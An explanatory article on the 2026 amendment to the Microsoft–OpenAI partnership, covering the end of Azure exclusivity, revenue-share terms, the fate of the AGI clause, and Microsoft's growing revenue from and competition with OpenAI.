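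Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the amendment as an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and no longer had to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resold on its cloud. Suppose a customer pays Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model on Azure and the revenue share is 20% (an illustrative figure; the announcement does not give the percentage). Before the amendment, Microsoft would have passed $20 to OpenAI. Now it keeps the full $100, but the customer can also buy the model from Amazon.

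Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, unless they reach a cap first. Previously, they could have stopped early if the panel had verified AGI. The companies did not publish the cap, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft is likely to receive more or less than before.

OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support ...". Foley paraphrased this exception as Microsoft being unable or unwilling. The difference could matter if Azure lacked a feature that Microsoft wanted to add. Under the literal wording, the exception would not apply and OpenAI would have to wait for Microsoft before launching elsewhere, whereas Foley's reading would let it launch on another cloud. The public summary does not settle which reading is correct, though the full contract may.

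### What each company gained

OpenAI gained access to customers who prefer other clouds. Foley pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft seemed to be approving what was already happening. But the amendment also removed a restriction in the February statement, which had kept OpenAI's stateless APIs on Azure even when Amazon was involved.

On the April call, two days after the announcement, Nadella emphasised what Microsoft had kept. He said the company would have a leading model "royalty free" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". He also said the partnership included OpenAI's business as a large customer and Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. Hood called the predictability of the revenue share "a real positive".

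Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, were less impressed with both companies. Wes Miller thought the amendment might distract regulators worried about customers becoming locked in to Microsoft. He also saw it as an acknowledgement that neither company was still clearly in the lead. David Berry argued that Microsoft could now choose the best models to offer, while OpenAI had to have the best ones to attract cloud providers. He called Anthropic arguably the industry leader.

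Berry's argument needs a qualification, because Microsoft could already offer Anthropic's models before the amendment. Microsoft lost the ability to offer OpenAI's models on terms that Amazon and Google could not match, which made its own models more useful for attracting customers to Azure. But it also no longer owed OpenAI a share of revenue when it resold OpenAI's models, so it had less to gain financially from persuading those customers to use MAI models instead.

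### Whether the AGI clause has ended

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It says only that OpenAI's revenue share payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Willison noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion.

The original clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial licence when OpenAI reached AGI, but the October 2025 agreement extended the licence to models built after AGI. Under that agreement, verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue share. The April 2026 amendment ended the exclusivity immediately and gave the revenue share a fixed end date.

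The companies did not say what happened to two smaller provisions. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods was to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The computing thresholds for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. Either provision could still be in force, in which case the panel might still have a role.

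Even so, the companies now have much less reason to argue about whether a system counts as AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue and sold its models more freely if the panel agreed that it had reached AGI, so Microsoft had an interest in a strict standard. Since April, at least in the published terms, neither company's revenue has depended on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

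### From partner to supplier, customer and competitor

In April Suleyman had used the contract to reassure people that the partnership would continue, but in June he used it to explain Microsoft's independence. He told VentureBeat at the Build conference that Microsoft had been "set free from our contract with OpenAI", according to *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026). The article dated this to roughly six months earlier, so he evidently meant the October agreement, which was then a little over seven months old.

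Microsoft had been free to pursue AGI since October, and the published terms of the April amendment gave it no new right to build models. Some coverage made this freedom seem newer. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, wrote that the companies had "just" rewritten their "prenup" and that Microsoft could now compete directly with OpenAI.

Microsoft now openly presented OpenAI as a competitor. In its Build keynote, Microsoft told developers that MAI-Transcribe-1.5 was "beating out Gemini and OpenAI models".

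But on the July earnings call Nadella also described OpenAI as a supplier and a customer. Microsoft sold OpenAI's latest models through Foundry and ran some of them on its own Maia 200 chips. OpenAI used Microsoft's Cobalt processors, and ChatGPT used Web IQ, a Microsoft service that gives AI agents information from the web. This was consistent with the companies' April announcement that they would keep working together on data centres, chips and cybersecurity.

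Microsoft also had a growing financial interest in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the second quarter of 2026. It could therefore profit from the success of either company, though both competed with its MAI models.

### Less reliance on OpenAI's models, more on its money

Microsoft's income from OpenAI grew quickly in 2026. It reached $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June, according to Microsoft's annual report, cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). This amount includes revenue share payments and equals about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331 billion. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about as much as Microsoft had earned from it in an average quarter that fiscal year.

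OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue was much larger. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, put it at around 70%, based on an analysis of Microsoft's filings. A rough check gives a similar share. In April Microsoft reported an annual revenue rate of $37 billion for its AI business, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that. The two amounts are not exactly comparable, because the $37 billion is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four and OpenAI also buys ordinary computing from Microsoft.

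Microsoft presented its dependence more favourably. Hood told investors in July that customers other than frontier model developers accounted for nearly 90% of the company's cloud revenue for the year and all of the latest quarter's growth in its order backlog. Her figures are compatible with Corden's because most of Microsoft's cloud business is not AI.

The July figures also imply that OpenAI still had at least $217 billion on order, about a third of Microsoft's backlog. The total backlog grew by 84% in a year, from about $368 billion to $678 billion. Without OpenAI, it grew by 25%. Even if none of the earlier backlog had come from OpenAI, other customers' orders would have grown to only about $461 billion, with OpenAI accounting for the rest.

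By the autumn, OpenAI was paying Microsoft still more. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the latest quarter, almost 11% of its revenue. That is about two-thirds more than the average quarter of the previous fiscal year. 24matins described the relationship as less exclusive but still financially close, and said Microsoft gave few details about the revenue's sources.

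Microsoft was replacing some of OpenAI's models in its products while earning more from OpenAI than ever. Better MAI models can reduce Microsoft's need for OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI is also a customer that spends $10 billion a quarter and would be hard to replace. If OpenAI cut its spending, Microsoft would have data centre capacity to fill, and using some of it for its own models would not by itself replace the lost revenue.
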